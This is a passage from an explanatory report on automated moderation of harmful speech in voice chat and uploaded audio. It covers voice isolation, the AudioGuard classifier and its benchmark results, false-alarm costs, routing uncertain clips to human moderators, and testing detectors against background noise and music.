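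Isolators can also delete speech from the person they should keep. On clean calls with only one speaker, Zolkepli's isolator altered the equivalent of 5.58% of the words in the transcript, compared with 2.92% for VoxLock. An earlier version had removed 23% of the caller's speech in the first three seconds. Zolkepli traced much of this to the training calls, none of which began with someone already talking.

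For moderation, choosing which speaker to keep is a bigger problem. In a game where each player has a separate microphone, removing other voices from a player's audio helps the platform blame the right person. In an uploaded video, a threat may come from a quieter second voice, which the isolator would delete, leaving a transcript that is accurate for the remaining voice but omits the threat.

Small isolators need modest computing power. Zolkepli's smallest uses 8.5% of one processor core per call, so 1,000 simultaneous calls would need about 85 cores.

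Denoising can also introduce or amplify demographic bias in speech recognition, according to work by Rai and others cited by Chondhekar and colleagues. The results for speech recognisers may not apply to classifiers that work directly on audio. In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, a commercial enhancer made deepfake detectors considerably more robust to noise. A platform therefore has to test the enhancer with the detector it uses.

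A platform might check both the original and the cleaned version of a clip and flag it if either looks harmful. This would help catch harmful speech that the cleaning damages, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each version produced false alarms on 1% of harmless clips, independently of the other, checking both would wrongly flag almost 2%.

### Separate judgements of sound and words

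AudioGuard, a system Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, analyses each clip along two paths. SoundGuard scores the waveform for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire or screams. ContentGuard transcribes the clip with Whisper and passes the text to a small language model, TextGuard, which labels it safe or assigns it to one of 15 risk categories.

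Rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule could flag a clip if:

child's voice ≥ 0.5 and sexual content ≥ 0.5

Other rules can use a single path, and each rule leads to an action: allow, block or review. Operators can change the rules without retraining the models, and a moderator can see which score triggered a decision.

Rules with "and" reduce false alarms, but they make misses more likely when a masker is present. Suppose music makes the recogniser miss a few words, and the score for sexual content falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The rule above then does not trigger, even if SoundGuard is almost certain that the speaker is a child.

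Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, and on four others. The English part of AudioSafetyBench has 13,535 clips. The team kept only clips on which all three annotators agreed, so the benchmark leaves out borderline cases that moderators regularly face. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AudioSafetyBench.

| | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio | AudioGuard |
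|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, voice and content both right | 35.7% | 28.9% | 83.2% |
| Speech, content alone | 93.4% | 84.6% | 93.6% |
| Sounds without speech | 74.9% | 72.0% | 87.6% |
| Speech with added background noise, voice and content both right | 35.5% | 27.4% | 79.3% |

AudioGuard's large lead on speech comes almost entirely from identifying the type of speaker, including particular celebrities. On content alone, it beat Gemini 3 by only 0.2 percentage points. A platform concerned about cloned voices may need to know the speaker's identity, but detecting threats in a game mostly depends on the content. AudioGuard was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds per clip compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3, although Gemini's figure includes the time to send the clip over the internet.

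The last row shows that Kang and colleagues did test speech with a masker. They mixed one of ten background recordings into each clip with a random overlap, and AudioGuard lost 3.9 percentage points. They don't report the SNR, so we can't tell whether the noise was loud enough to make this a good result. They also don't separate misses from false alarms, or errors about the voice from errors about the words.

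The sound path can't recover words that the transcript has lost. SoundGuard recognises certain voices and noises, and an insult from an unknown adult with a song playing over it contains none of these. The classifier by Ba and colleagues also learned from harmful delivery, so it might catch a frightening clip when music hides the words but not the tone. One part of the classifier identifies the source of the harm and the other identifies its category. Ba and colleagues train the two parts separately and then together, to reduce interference between the tasks.

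Training TextGuard on faulty transcripts raised its accuracy on the benchmark's speech slightly, from 90.2% to 93.6%. The team made these transcripts by turning written sentences into synthetic speech and transcribing it, which introduced realistic recognition errors. This training helps with misspelled or garbled sentences, but not when the only violent word is missing from the transcript.

The benchmark's harmless but suspicious clips could be used to measure false alarms. The English content test has 4,275 of them and as many harmful clips, but Kang and colleagues report no separate false-alarm rate. If the speech results cover equal numbers of harmful and harmless clips, TextGuard's 93.6% accuracy means its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 12.8%.

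Some of the figures also conflict. On recordings made with ElevenLabs voices, AudioGuard got both judgements right 89.0% of the time but the sound judgement right only 79.0% of the time, which is impossible if both figures cover the same clips.

AudioGuard's average accuracy on the benchmark was 86.6% with all thresholds at 0.5, 82.3% at 0.3 and 40.4% at 0.9. If a masker lowers AudioGuard's scores, a threshold that worked well on clean speech may be too high.

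### What extra false alarms cost

Most voice chat is harmless, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects many people. Suppose a platform checks a million clips, of which 5,000 are harmful, and its detector catches 80% of the harmful ones. The last column shows the result if a defence against maskers raises detection to 90% but triples the false-alarm rate.

| | Original detector | More false alarms | More false alarms and fewer misses |
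|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips caught | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Harmless clips flagged | 9,950 | 29,850 | 29,850 |
| Precision | 28.7% | 11.8% | 13.1% |

In the last case, the platform catches 500 more harmful clips but wrongly flags 19,900 more harmless ones, about 40 for each extra harmful clip caught. That might be acceptable if a person checks every flag before anything happens to the speaker, but it would be hard to defend if the flags led to automatic warnings or bans.

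In Wang and colleagues' retraining experiment, false alarms tripled, from about 4 to 12 in 300 harmless clips. With such small numbers, the rise could be partly chance, but a platform would want to find out before using the retrained version.

Treating noise as suspicious would concentrate false alarms on people who record in noisy places. Suppose a fifth of the million clips are noisy, and noisy clips are no more likely to be harmful than quiet ones. If the platform lowers its threshold for noisy clips, and their false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5% while the rate for quiet clips stays at 1%, it will wrongly flag 9,950 noisy clips and 7,960 quiet ones. People in noisy places would then receive 56% of the false alarms while producing 20% of the clips.

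The same people would be flagged repeatedly, because someone who shares a room, works in a kitchen or has a cheap microphone will usually have noisy audio the next day too. A player with 200 harmless clips a month would get ten false flags instead of two. Some people can't choose a quieter place. Chondhekar and colleagues note that noise in hospitals often far exceeds the 40 dB the World Health Organization recommends there.

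Noise is also poor evidence of intent, since deliberate and accidental noise can sound the same. A platform can still estimate the noise to choose a suitable recogniser or to warn moderators that a transcript is unreliable, without counting the noise against the speaker.

### Sending doubtful clips to people

Reviewing only the clips that the system flags does little to catch the harmful ones it misses. Low-confidence routing also sends moderators clips that the system couldn't judge reliably, for example because the speech recogniser had little confidence in its transcript. Moderators who listen to the original audio may make out a threat that is missing from the transcript.

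Confidence is an imperfect guide to transcript accuracy, though. Li and colleagues compared Parakeet's transcripts of noisy and cleaned versions of 2,640 recordings. In 1,099 cases one transcript had more errors than the other, and in 240 of these, or 22%, Parakeet's confidence was higher for the worse one. A system that routes clips by confidence would overlook some bad transcripts.

Disagreement between the two transcripts is another possible signal, but it is too common to use by itself. In Li and colleagues' test, the error rates differed for 42% of the recordings. A platform could send only the clips where the choice of transcript changes the text classifier's decision.

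If each clip takes 30 seconds to review, moderators need about 116 hours for the original detector's 13,950 flags and 282 hours for the 33,850 flags at the higher false-alarm rate. Sending them another 2% of all clips because of low confidence would add about 167 hours. Like annotators, moderators are exposed to toxic speech, and the people they listen to lose some privacy even if they said nothing wrong.

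Moderators can save much of that time by reviewing clips the detector was unsure about. The original detector leaves about 986,000 clips unflagged, of which 1,000 are harmful, so moderators who picked from them at random would find about one harmful clip in every 986. If 20,000 low-confidence clips contained 200 of the missed ones, moderators who reviewed those would find one in every 100. They still need to review a small random sample, because they would otherwise never find the harmful clips that the detector confidently passed.

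### Testing each masker at each level

Platforms can only choose between these defences if they test them under the conditions their users create. *MSI-Bench* used the same recordings at every level and compared models with listeners. Platforms could extend this design to harmless sentences and to more maskers, such as steady noise, instrumental music and songs. The tests should use the detector's normal threshold.

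Such a test needs far more than 20 clips for each combination. To measure a miss rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, researchers need around 250 harmful clips. Five maskers at five levels would require 6,250 mixtures, but software can make them all from the same 250 sentences. Measuring false alarms takes larger samples because they are rarer. If each detector were tested on a separate set of clips, each set would need nearly 800 harmless clips for an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%.

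Clip length also affects how well voice isolators perform in tests. Earlier tests used excerpts with at most four seconds in which other people talked and the caller was silent. In one collection of real recordings, Zolkepli found that half of the time when only other people were talking came in stretches of about 17 seconds or longer. During such stretches, some isolators that did well on short excerpts stopped isolating the caller and let the other voice through.

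The platform has to repeat the test whenever it changes the recogniser, the enhancer, the classifier or the threshold, since each change can undo an earlier improvement. It also needs new recordings of noise and music from time to time, because a detector can improve on the sounds in its test without improving on others. Publishing the results would help other researchers, but detailed descriptions of failures could also help people avoid detection. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their benchmark.
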